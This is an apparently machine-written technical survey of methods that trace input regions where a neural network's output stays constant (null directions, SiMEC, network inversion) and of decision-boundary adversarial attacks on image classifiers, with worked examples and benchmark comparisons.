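For a very confident classifier, keeping the confidence for one class fixed almost fixes the whole output. If the confidence for "goose" stays at 0.997, the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.003, so none of them can change much. The robust DeiT-S gave its source images an average confidence of only 0.76. On such a network, almost a quarter of the probability could move from other birds to "Scottish terrier" while the confidence for "goose" stayed the same. Holding the whole output constant prevents this, and it also makes sense for networks that predict quantities instead of classes.

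### The Jacobian and its null directions

The *Jacobian* J of a network is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input number. Row j is the gradient of output j. A small step v changes the outputs by approximately Jv, whose entries are the inner products of v with the rows. A *null direction* is a non-zero v with Jv = 0, so it is orthogonal to every row, whereas LST's projected step has to be orthogonal to only one row.

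Suppose a network has three inputs, two outputs, and a Jacobian with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A null direction (a, b, c) must satisfy a + c = 0 and b + c = 0, so it must be a multiple of (1, 1, −1). If we held only the first output constant, we could also step along (0, 1, 0), but that would raise the second output.

To compare steps that do change the output, one needs a measure of how large a change is. Let G be a symmetric matrix that assigns the squared length wᵀGw to an output change w, and let this be positive for every non-zero w. Substituting w = Jv gives

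(Jv)ᵀ G (Jv) = vᵀ (JᵀGJ) v.

The matrix JᵀGJ is the *pullback* of G to the input space. It measures an input step by the size of the output change the step causes. If G is the identity matrix, the pullback in the example has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. To first order, a step along (1, 1, −1) leaves the output unchanged, and a step of length 1 along (1, 1, 2) changes it by √3, the most any step of that length can achieve.

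Since G gives every non-zero output change a positive length, the pullback has the same null directions as J, whatever G is. In numerical computation, however, the choice of G affects which directions appear null. The Euclidean metric adds up the squared changes in confidence. The Fisher information metric first divides each squared change by the confidence of its class, so a given change counts 900 times as much at a confidence of 0.001 as at 0.9.

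In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, Benfenati and Marta (2022) build a theory on this pullback, which they call a singular metric because some non-zero steps have length zero. A *null curve* follows null directions throughout, so its length is also zero. Two inputs belong to the same equivalence class if a null curve joins them. They prove that all inputs in a class have the same output. Inputs with the same output may still be in different classes, because they may lie on separate surfaces that no null curve connects.

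An ImageNet classifier's 1,000 softmax outputs always add up to 1, so the rows of its Jacobian add up to zero and at most 999 are independent. At least 150,528 − 999 = 149,529 independent directions are therefore null at every point where the Jacobian exists. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten classes, the minimum is 775. As with LST, these numbers don't measure how good the classifier is, since a perfect one would have the same minimum number of null directions.

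Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so a walk that keeps the softmax outputs fixed can still shift all the logits by the same amount. The exact construction for invertible networks in 2018 kept the logits themselves fixed, which is one more constraint.

### Following a single null curve

If there is just one null direction at each point, the equivalence class is a curve. Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, trace this curve with an algorithm called SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class). At each point, SiMEC computes the pullback, finds the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero and takes a step of length δ along it. Software may return an eigenvector v at one point and −v at the next, which would send the walk back the way it came. SiMEC therefore reverses any eigenvector that has a negative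 inner product with the previous step.

In one experiment, a small network learned the function e^(x² + y² − 2), whose contours are circles. The walk started at (0.25, 0.25). With δ = 0.000002, it traced the circle with an output error of less than a millionth. With δ = 0.05, it followed the circle for a few steps and then strayed outwards.

The tangent steps explain both results. On a circle, each step adds δ² to the squared radius, which starts at 0.125. The 150 long steps add 0.375, enough to double the radius. The 1.5 million short steps add only 0.000006, which changes the output by about 0.0000009, in agreement with the reported error. But going once around even this small circle takes about 1.1 million short steps.

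SiMEC needs such short steps because it has no restoring step. One could add one for the whole output. If the outputs have drifted by e, the shortest first-order correction is

−Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e,

provided the rows of J are independent. For softmax outputs, whose rows are not, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse. In the three-input example, if both outputs have risen by 0.3, this correction subtracts (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) from the input and brings both back.

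Benfenati and Marta monitor the error through the *energy* of the path, which is the sum of the squared lengths of its steps under the pullback. This may miss the drift, because a pullback evaluated at the start of each step gives every step zero length by construction, however strongly the contour curves. Comparing the current output with the original one is simpler and safer.

A second kind of error occurs because a null curve can lead to pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. One can stop the walk there or move the point to the nearest valid input, but that move doesn't follow a null direction and usually changes the output.

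Stopping at the edge of the permitted region can also make a search miss points inside it. This happened in an experiment with a classifier for points above and below a sine curve. Benfenati and Marta wanted to find all the points that the network assigned to the upper class with a probability above 90%. They combined SiMEC with a second algorithm, SiMExp, which steps along eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues to move from one equivalence class to another. The search left a gap inside the permitted rectangle because the contours through that area met SiMExp's path only beyond the upper edge. Extending the search past the edge filled the gap.

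Some of these experiments have a known right answer. One network learned the temperature of an ideal gas from its pressure and volume, so its equivalence classes should be curves of constant temperature. The walk reproduced such a curve when the network was accurate and a visibly different one when it was not. In both cases the walk followed what the network had learned, so any error in the network shows up when the curve is compared with the gas law. Images rarely have a known right answer, so people have to judge the results for a photograph of a goose, for example.

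### Random walks on larger classes

An equivalence class with 775 null directions is too large to map completely. In *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), Benfenati and Marta calculate that stepping both ways along every null direction and repeating this ten times would produce so many images that their count would have more than 2,300 digits. Their algorithm takes a random walk instead. At each point, it finds all the null eigenvectors, combines them with random weights and takes one step along the result.

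The same paper extends the method to networks with ReLUs, where the size of an equivalence class can vary. For example, a network that computes max(0, x − y) has constant output only along lines parallel to x = y when x is greater than y. When x is smaller, the output is zero everywhere, so the half-plane forms a single class. A walk that crosses into this half-plane goes from one null direction, along which the output doesn't change, to two. Benfenati and Marta detect the crossing by counting these directions.

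For a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, the count stays the same. The modified algorithm therefore also compares the entries of the pullback before and after a step, and ends the walk if any of them changes by more than a threshold. This rule makes sense for a single layer but is too strict for a whole network, as the function max(0, x) + y shows. Its contour at the value 1 is the line y = 1 for negative x and the line x + y = 1 for positive x. The two meet at (0, 1), so the class bends at the border but continues across it, even though the entries of the pullback jump there. On ResNet-50, with its nine million ReLUs, a walk under this rule would end almost immediately. Benfenati and Marta recommend the plain algorithm in high dimensions, because the comparison is slow and numerical error blurs the borders anyway.

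They tested the plain algorithm on a convolutional network that classified 98% of MNIST digits correctly. The network used average pooling because they consider max pooling discontinuous. Max pooling is actually continuous, though like a ReLU it is not differentiable everywhere, so avoiding it seems unnecessary.

After 1,000 steps from a picture of a zero, the network still gave "zero" a probability of 99.78114%. After the same number of steps from a five, it gave "five" 99.63834%. After 1,000 SiMExp steps from a four, the probability of "four" fell from 99.7% to about 30%, while "nine" rose to about 70%. The final picture looks somewhat like a nine, so the network's change of answer was reasonable.

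The constant output for the zero is weak evidence of a blind spot, because a random walk doesn't get far from its start. After k steps of equal length in independent random directions, it is typically only √k step lengths away, so a thousand steps take it about as far as 32 steps in a straight line. The result is the original digit plus noise that doesn't affect the network's output and that people would ignore too. Benfenati and Marta suggest using such walks to study resistance to noise. The walks are better suited to that than to finding a very different image with the same output, such as a terrier classified as a goose.

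Saturation also makes null directions harder to identify, because the eigenvalues of the Euclidean pullback shrink roughly in proportion to (1 − f)², where f is the top confidence. For the picture of the zero, this factor is about 0.000005. A program that treats every eigenvalue below 0.00001 as zero could therefore accept directions as null even though they change the output. Short steps limit the resulting error, but a longer walk would need a threshold that adapts to the largest eigenvalue.

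### Transformers, images and text

In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024), Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues applied the two algorithms to Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A Transformer first turns each piece of its input, such as a word or an image patch, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The walk moves through the embeddings because, unlike words, they can change in small steps. It can change all the embeddings or only those of selected words or patches.

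The default length of a SiMEC step is 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the pullback. In the three-input example, λ is 3 and the step length is 0.58. The square root of λ is the fastest rate at which the output can change at the current point, so a sensitive network gets shorter steps. But this rate is a poor guide to curvature, which makes a null step drift. If a classifier's confidence is so high that λ falls to 0.0001, the step length is 100. Benfenati and colleagues advise keeping the step length δ small, though this slows exploration.

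After the walk, a decoder turns the embeddings back into something people can read. For the image model, Benfenati and colleagues built the decoder from the weights of the embedding layer. For the language model BERT, they used a version of BERT trained to fill in missing words. Before decoding, they also limited the embeddings to the range found in real data. Neither step follows null directions. The decoder has to output actual words, so the decoded sentence can be in a different equivalence class even if its embeddings stayed in the original one.

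This happened in the experiments, where a BERT model trained to detect hate speech gave a different answer for some of the sentences that SiMEC produced from eight starting sentences. In those cases, the probability of the original answer stayed roughly constant over the walk and was higher than with SiMExp, which suggests that SiMEC preserved something even where the label changed. A test on 14 handwritten fours gave a similar pattern. In another test, BERT had to fill in a missing word in eight sentences, and where its answer stayed the same, SiMExp didn't lower the probability of that answer as intended. These results show that the procedure runs on Transformers, but there were too few starting inputs to establish how reliably it preserves an answer.

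Large eigenvalues also mark the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. On a collection of annotated hate speech, scores based on the eigenvalues had an average similarity of 0.707 to people's markings of the important words, compared with 0.700 for the better of two existing methods. Benfenati and colleagues take this as proof that their method is more effective, but the difference is too small to support that, given a standard deviation of about 0.3 for both methods.

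### The cost of eigendecomposition

On an A100 GPU, a thousand steps of SiMEC took an average of 339 seconds per image on a small vision transformer for MNIST and 7,089 seconds, almost two hours, per sentence on BERT. Benfenati and colleagues compared SiMEC with a simple method that perturbs an image at random and checks whether the label stays the same. The random method produced up to 36,000 images in the time SiMEC needed for 1,000, but nearly all were blank or almost uniform. On average, only 19 per run passed a minimum test of contrast, while all the SiMEC images passed. This favours SiMEC over simple random search, though a random method that stayed closer to real digits would be a stronger baseline.

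The slowest operation is finding the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix, where n is the number of input values. The time this takes is proportional to n³. An ImageNet input has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so each eigendecomposition would take about seven million times as long. Just storing the matrix as 32-bit numbers would take about 90 gigabytes.

Most of this work is avoidable. To get a random null step, one can take any random vector r and subtract the part that lies in the span of the rows of J:

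r − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jr.

In the example, subtracting the sum of the two rows, (1, 1, 2), from the random vector (0, 0, 3) gives (−1, −1, 1), which is null. This is LST's projection with several gradients instead of one. The matrix JJᵀ has only as many rows as the network has outputs, so for ImageNet it is 1,000 × 1,000. Computing the Jacobian still takes about a thousand backward passes.

### Moving across the classes

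The same geometry can also be used to change the network's output. *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) describes the equivalence classes as the leaves of a *foliation*, a division of space into layers like the pages of a book. Moving within a leaf keeps the output constant, so someone who wants to change it should move across the leaves.

An attack by Zhao and colleagues takes one straight step along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is (1, 1, 2) in the example. Tron and colleagues split this step in two. After using part of the permitted length, they recompute the pullback, here of the Fisher metric, and follow its new leading eigenvector, so the path can bend with the leaves.

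Their toy network shows where this helps. It has two inputs and predicts 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so opposite corners of the unit square belong to the same class. Near the centre, a straight step away from one corner may cross two boundaries and end near the opposite corner, leaving the prediction unchanged. The two-step attack changed the network's prediction slightly more often than the one-step attack over the whole square, and its advantage was about twice as large near the centre, where the leaves curve most. On MNIST, its advantage was greatest for perturbations of intermediate size. The leaves hardly bend over a small perturbation, and two straight steps approximate a curved path poorly when the perturbation is large.

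### Building an input from a chosen output

One can also choose an output and work backwards to an input that produces it, without the starting image that a walk needs. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) do this one layer at a time for networks made of linear layers and invertible activation functions. They first take logarithms of the desired class probabilities, which undoes the softmax up to a constant. They then alternately invert activation functions and linear layers until they reach the pixels.

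A linear layer with more inputs than outputs has no unique inverse. If the layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and both outputs should be 3, the shortest solution is (1, 1, 2). Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) leaves the outputs unchanged, so (3, 3, 0) is also a solution. Pattichis and colleagues add a random null vector of this kind at every layer. Because the layer is linear, a null vector of any length leaves its output unchanged, so the method doesn't drift with distance as a walk does.

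The method has other sources of error. An activation function may be unable to produce the value that the next layer needs. SELU, the function used in the experiments, never goes below about −1.76, so if a null vector requires a value of −3, no input to SELU can produce it. Pattichis and colleagues also discard parts of the inverse that would magnify small errors, which makes the inverse approximate. They therefore run every finished image through the network as a check. These safeguards and the chosen size of the random vectors limit which inputs the method finds, so their statement that it generates all possible inputs for a given output is true at most in principle.

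For other architectures, including Transformers, they use a root-finding method that starts from a random image and uses the Jacobian to adjust it until the network gives the desired output. This took at most 30 iterations. They tried it on two vision transformers fine-tuned on MNIST, including one based on DINOv3 (2025) with 99.8% accuracy.

Almost all the resulting images look like random noise. Only those from a network with a single linear layer somewhat resemble digits. In the abstract, Pattichis and colleagues describe the scores as near-perfect, meaning a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for every other. A ten-class classifier must distribute its probability somehow, even on noise, but it doesn't have to put 90% on one digit, so the networks are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data.

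Both methods show that noise-like images exist in the high-confidence regions, which agrees with the large effective dimensions that Fort and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. They don't show how common these images are compared with recognizable digits, or that the networks represent digits mainly as noise, because the methods themselves introduce the noise. The root-finding method starts from a random image and has to meet only ten conditions, one of them redundant, so it can adjust the image without ever making it look like a digit. The layerwise method adds random vectors.

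### Matching embeddings

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, use gradient-based optimisation to adjust an image until its embedding matches that of any other chosen image, rather than holding a class confidence or the final output constant. The embedding is the model's internal summary of the whole picture, on which later components base their answers. If two pictures have exactly the same embedding, every classifier that uses only this embedding must give them the same output, whatever its classes are.

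Matching embeddings is a stronger form of agreement than equal class probabilities, but the method uses optimisation rather than a contour walk. The embedding changes throughout the search, and only the final image has to match. The search therefore doesn't show whether a path of constant embedding connects the two images.

### How the methods compare with LST

| Method | What stays fixed | Access needed | Cost | Typical result |
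|---|---|---|---|---|
| LST | One class's confidence, within a tolerance | Gradient of one loss | One gradient per step | Near-copy of a chosen target |
| Random walk, Benfenati and Marta | Every output, to first order | Full Jacobian | Eigendecomposition at every step | Starting image with added noise |
| Walk among embeddings, Benfenati and colleagues | Every output, until decoding | Jacobian for the embeddings, and a decoder | 339 or 7,089 seconds per 1,000 steps | Altered image or sentence |
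| Two-step attack, Tron and colleagues | Nothing | Full Jacobian | Two leading eigenvectors | Adversarial example |
| Layerwise inversion, Pattichis and colleagues | A chosen output, approximately | All weights | One matrix decomposition per layer | Noise-like image |
| Root finding, Pattichis and colleagues | A chosen output, at the end only | Jacobian | Up to 30 iterations | Noise-like image |
| Embedding matching, Salman and colleagues | An embedding, at the end only | Gradients | Many gradient steps | Image with another image's embedding |

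LST is the only walk in the table with a target image, which is why it ends at a recognizable picture of something else. The null walks could have a target too. At each step, one would take the vector from the current image to the terrier photograph, subtract its components along all the rows of the Jacobian and step along what remains.

If the 999 independent rows were random relative to the difference between the photographs, the earlier estimate for 1,000 random directions would apply, and the walk would end at an RMSE of about 0.03, or eight brightness levels, from the terrier. The rows are not random, and curved contours could help or hinder the walk, so this estimate gives only the rough scale. If the walk did end that close, an ordinary network would give a goose and an image very like a terrier the same confidence in each of the 1,000 classes, as the invertible network did in 2018.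 With about a thousand backward passes per step, a 400-step walk would take roughly a quarter of an hour per image on the hardware used for LST.

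## Walks along the decision boundary

Several years before LST, researchers walked along a different contour to find the smallest change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. They followed the *decision boundary* between two classes y and t, the set of inputs for which both classes have the same logit, z_y(x) = z_t(x), and therefore the same confidence. This boundary is the contour z_y − z_t = 0.

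In a two-class network, the decision boundary is also the contour where confidence is one half. With 1,000 classes, it generally isn't a confidence contour, because the two leading classes may tie at 0.45 in one place and at 0.2 in another. An attack that accepts any wrong answer uses the smallest difference between the correct class's score and any wrong class's score, which reaches zero as soon as one wrong class ties with the correct one.

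LST looks for a large change to the input that leaves the network's answer the same. A boundary walk starts from an input that the network already misclassifies, often one that looks nothing like the clean image, and moves along the boundary towards the clean image, so that the perturbation shrinks while the input stays misclassified. Most gradient attacks instead start at or near the clean image and change it until the answer flips.

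### Where a boundary walk ends

In a two-dimensional example, the clean image is at the origin and the network misclassifies everything above the line x₂ = 2. A walk starts on the line at (5, 2), 5.39 from the clean image. The vector from there to the clean image is (−5, −2), and removing its component perpendicular to the line leaves (−5, 0). Steps that each cover half the remaining distance along the line lead to (2.5, 2) and (1.25, 2), which are 3.20 and 2.36 from the clean image. The walk approaches (0, 2), the nearest boundary point, as the earlier linear derivation predicts.

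A curved boundary can trap the walk. Suppose the network classifies correctly only inside the ellipse x₁²/16 + x₂²/4 = 1, and the clean image is at (0, 0.5). The nearest boundary point is (0, 2), at a distance of 1.5. But a walk that reaches (0, −2), at a distance of 2.5, stops there because the direction to the clean image is at right angles to the boundary and all neighbouring boundary points are further away. To reach (0, 2), the walk would have to go around one end of the ellipse, where the distance from the clean image rises to about 4. With very small steps, every walk that starts below x₂ = −1/6 ends at (0, −2), with a perturbation two-thirds longer than necessary.

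### Random steps and labels

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted label. It starts from random noise that the network doesn't assign to the correct class, then repeats four operations:

1. Draw a random perturbation and scale its length to a fraction δ of the current distance to the clean image.
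2. Add it and pull the result back onto the sphere around the clean image, so that the distance stays the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, move inwards by a fraction ε of the distance.
4. Keep the new image if its label is also wrong. Otherwise, stay at the last misclassified image.

The attack adjusts both fractions, δ and ε, as it runs. Next to a flat boundary, about half of small random steps should end on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much over the length of a step, and the attack lowers δ. It adjusts ε according to how often the inward steps succeed, and has converged when ε approaches zero.

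Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The table gives their median squared distances converted to RMSE, in brightness levels out of 256. The last column gives the average number of passes through ResNet-50 per image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Passes on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
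| FGSM | 52 | 1.3 | 0.26 | not reported |
| DeepFool | 17 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 7 forward, 37 backward |
| Carlini and Wagner | 12 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 16,000 forward, 16,000 backward |
| Boundary Attack | 15 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1,200,000 forward |

The perturbations are about as small as those of the gradient attacks, but finding them takes far more queries, because an image has so many dimensions that a random step hardly moves it away from the boundary, and each query returns only a label. Brendel and colleagues point out that far fewer queries are enough if the perturbation only has to be invisible to people.

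They also found the kind of trap that the ellipse illustrates. Ten runs on the same image ended in essentially two different perturbations, but these were similar in size, so in this case it hardly mattered which one a run reached.

A targeted version of the Boundary Attack resembles the goose and terrier experiment, which came six years later. The researchers started from a correctly classified Dalmatian and walked towards a photograph of a tiger cat, accepting only images that the network still labelled as a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, they saw a clear picture of a cat with no trace of the dog. With random target classes on the network VGG-19, the median RMSE was 0.8 levels, compared with 0.6 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both figures are lower than the roughly 2 levels for LST's walks on the normal ResNet-50, but the networks differ, and the Boundary Attack accepts an image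 even if the required class barely leads.

The attack uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. Brendel and colleagues tested this on *defensive distillation*, which trains a network at a high softmax temperature and then runs it at a temperature of 1, which saturates the softmax. FGSM failed on the distilled networks. The Boundary Attack's median perturbation grew from 15.3 to 16.5 levels on MNIST and from 0.60 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that distillation doesn't make networks significantly more robust, although the median perturbation on CIFAR-10 grew by about half.

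The attack also worked on two commercial services from the company Clarifai, which recognize brands and celebrities. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but most had an RMSE of roughly 8 to 25 levels. The researchers describe the noise as slightly noticeable in some images, though at 25 levels it would be easy to see.

### Replacing random steps with gradients

Two years later, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, used gradients to find the direction of the boundary. Let x be the clean image, x̃ the current one, a the difference z_y − z_t at x̃, and b the gradient of that difference. The attack chooses the step s that solves

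minimize ‖x − x̃ − s‖, subject to b · s = −a and ‖s‖² ≤ r,

while keeping every colour value within its permitted range. The first condition puts the new image on the boundary, as far as a flat approximation can. The paper prints it without the minus sign, but this must be a slip, because to first order such a step would double a instead of removing it. The second condition limits the step to a *trust region*, in which the flat approximation should be good enough.

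If neither the trust region nor the colour range restricts the step, the solution for Euclidean distance is

s = Δx − [(b · Δx + a)/‖b‖²] b, where Δx = x − x̃.

On the boundary, a is zero, and s is LST's projected step at full length. Off the boundary, the term with a brings the image back, so the formula combines LST's projected and restoring steps. For example, with Δx = (3, 4), b = (0, 2) and a = 1, the step is (3, −0.5), which lowers a by 1.

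The attack starts from the nearest image in the data that the network assigns to another class. It then halves the interval between this image and the clean one up to ten times to find the boundary. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable at the boundary, whereas attacks that start near the clean image can get stuck where the gradient is masked.

They tested six networks on 1,000 validation images each, trying many settings for every attack. The main new competing attack was DDN ("decoupling direction and norm"). It takes a gradient step and then resets the length of the perturbation, making it slightly shorter if the current image is misclassified and slightly longer if not, so the image moves back and forth across the boundary. The table gives the median Euclidean length of the perturbations when any wrong answer counts as a success.

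| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | Gradient-based boundary walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, normal ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

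The boundary walk was never worse, but it was much better only on the first two networks. It usually got close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack often needed several hundred. The Boundary Attack's earlier median for ResNet-50 converts to a length of 0.12. The two studies used different images, but the Boundary Attack seems to have found perturbations with 1.2 million label queries that were about as small as those the boundary walk found with a few dozen gradients.

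When limited to changing each colour value by at most 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 37%, while the better of two versions of PGD lowered it to 50%. The attack was also less sensitive to its settings. Making the trust region a hundred times too large or too small changed its performance by less than 15%, while a tenfold error in the learning rate reduced the performance of Carlini and Wagner's attack by almost half.

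Repeated runs mattered more than tuning. Using one setting instead of eight made the results 4% worse, but also cutting the runs per image from five to one brought the total decline to between 15% and 19%. This is consistent with single walks sometimes getting trapped.

### Reaching the boundary first

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) presents *boundary projection*, an attack designed to work with a small, fixed number of gradients. Let g be the gradient of log f_y, scaled to length 1, where f_y is the confidence in the correct class. In the first stage, the attack starts at the clean image x and repeatedly steps along −g until the label changes. The steps start small and lengthen as a factor γ rises linearly towards 1.

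The second stage shortens the perturbation p = x̃ − x. Its component along the gradient is r = p · g. What happens next depends on the current label:

- If the label is wrong, the attack sets a shorter target length, ε = γ‖p‖. It stays in the plane through x̃ at right angles to g and moves to x + r g + √(ε² − r²) u, where u is the unit vector from x + r g towards x̃. If ε is less than the size of r, it moves to x + r g, the point in the plane closest to the clean image.
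- If the label is correct, the attack allows a longer perturbation, ε = ‖p‖/γ, and moves along −g until the image is that far from x.

As an example of the first case, suppose the clean image x is at the origin, x̃ is at (3, 4), g is (0, −1) and γ is 0.9. The perturbation has length 5, so ε is 4.5. Since r is −4, the point x + r g is (0, 4), and √(4.5² − 4²) is 2.06. The new image is (2.06, 4), which is closer to the clean image than x̃ is but at the same height as x̃.

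This plane is tangent to a contour of the correct class's confidence. With more than two classes, that contour is not the decision boundary. Boundary projection therefore moves in the same plane as LST's projected step and stays near the boundary by switching between its two cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images. They measured distances after rounding every colour value to a whole brightness level, since an attacker has to store the result as an ordinary image. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the successful perturbations, with success rates in brackets.

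| Attack | Gradients | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100 | 1.94 (100%) | 0.56 (99%) | 1.70 (100%) |
| DDN | 20 | 1.40 (82%) | 0.63 (100%) | 1.18 (99%) |
| DDN | 100 | 1.41 (100%) | 0.21 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) |
| Boundary projection | 20 | 1.45 (100%) | 0.49 (97%) | 0.35 (100%) |
| Boundary projection | 100 | 1.37 (100%) | 0.30 (97%) | 0.28 (100%) |

On ImageNet, boundary projection with 20 gradients did better than DDN with 100. On CIFAR-10, DDN did better with 100 gradients, in both distance and success rate.

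Rounding explains much of boundary projection's lead over Carlini and Wagner's attack. Boundary projection's average perturbation on ImageNet has a length of 0.28, equivalent to changing about 5,100 colour values by one level each, so careless rounding can easily change the image more than the perturbation does. When Zhang and colleagues rounded their own images only at the end, as they did for Carlini and Wagner's attack, their average rose to 1.43, not far below the other attack's 1.70.

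DDN rounds on every pass. When boundary projection used the same plain rounding, it reached 0.41 after 20 gradients and 0.32 after 100, compared with 1.18 and 0.43 for DDN. Its advantage over DDN therefore comes mainly from the walk.

Because the attack was fast, the researchers also used it for adversarial training. On MNIST, attackers needed perturbations about 20% larger to fool the resulting model than to fool one trained with DDN. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result.

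### How these attacks rank now

The inventors of each attack made these comparisons themselves, in 2017 and 2019. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under common rules, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its benchmark for each image was the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. An attack that always matches this benchmark has an *optimality* of 100%.

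DDN ranked first for Euclidean distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with an optimality of 92.9% on CIFAR-10. A budget of about 1,000 gradients probably suits it, since the hopping that slowed it down over 20 gradients has time to settle. A version of APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size, ranked first when distance was measured by the largest change to any colour value, and an attack called σ-zero ranked first when it was measured by the number of changed values.

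The gradient-based boundary walk of 2019 was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with an optimality of 31% for Euclidean distance and a success rate of 38%. These results are weak evidence about the method itself, because on four of the five networks the implementation made at most two backward passes per image on average, so the walk hardly began. On the undefended network, its success rate of 5.4% is about the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The implementation probably used up its forward passes looking for a starting point. On the one network where it computed many gradients, it reached an optimality of 78.5%, well below DDN's 98%.

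The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which produced the CIFAR-10 distances quoted earlier, also uses flat approximations of the boundary but did better. One implementation scored between 86% and 97% on four of the networks, but only about 1% on the fifth, whose defence obscures gradients. Cinà and colleagues did not include boundary projection or the original Boundary Attack in the benchmark.

Finding a single best attack has since become less important. *Adversarial Frontiers* builds on AttackBench by combining attacks, at each stage giving more queries to the attack with the largest gain per query. It compares the result with AutoAttack, the standard fixed set of four attacks, on 13 defended networks that were not used to choose the combination. For Euclidean distance, a combination limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566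 queries.

Walking along the boundary is still more central to attacks that can obtain only labels. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls the original Boundary Attack pioneering but extremely inefficient because it searches blindly. A successor, HopSkipJump, estimates the boundary's direction from random queries around a boundary point, then returns to the boundary by binary search. TtBA also uses the boundary's curvature to escape local minima like the one on the ellipse. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes another approach, which searches for boundary points along a semicircle in a two-dimensional slice of input space.

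Other label-only attacks search over directions from the clean image instead of walking along the boundary. For each direction v, they define g(v) as the shortest distance along v at which the label changes, and look for the direction that minimizes g(v). *GuidedRay* (2026), which uses this kind of search, notes that most earlier methods focus on shrinking a perturbation once they have a useful starting point or direction. GuidedRay instead uses images from the target class to help find a good initial direction.
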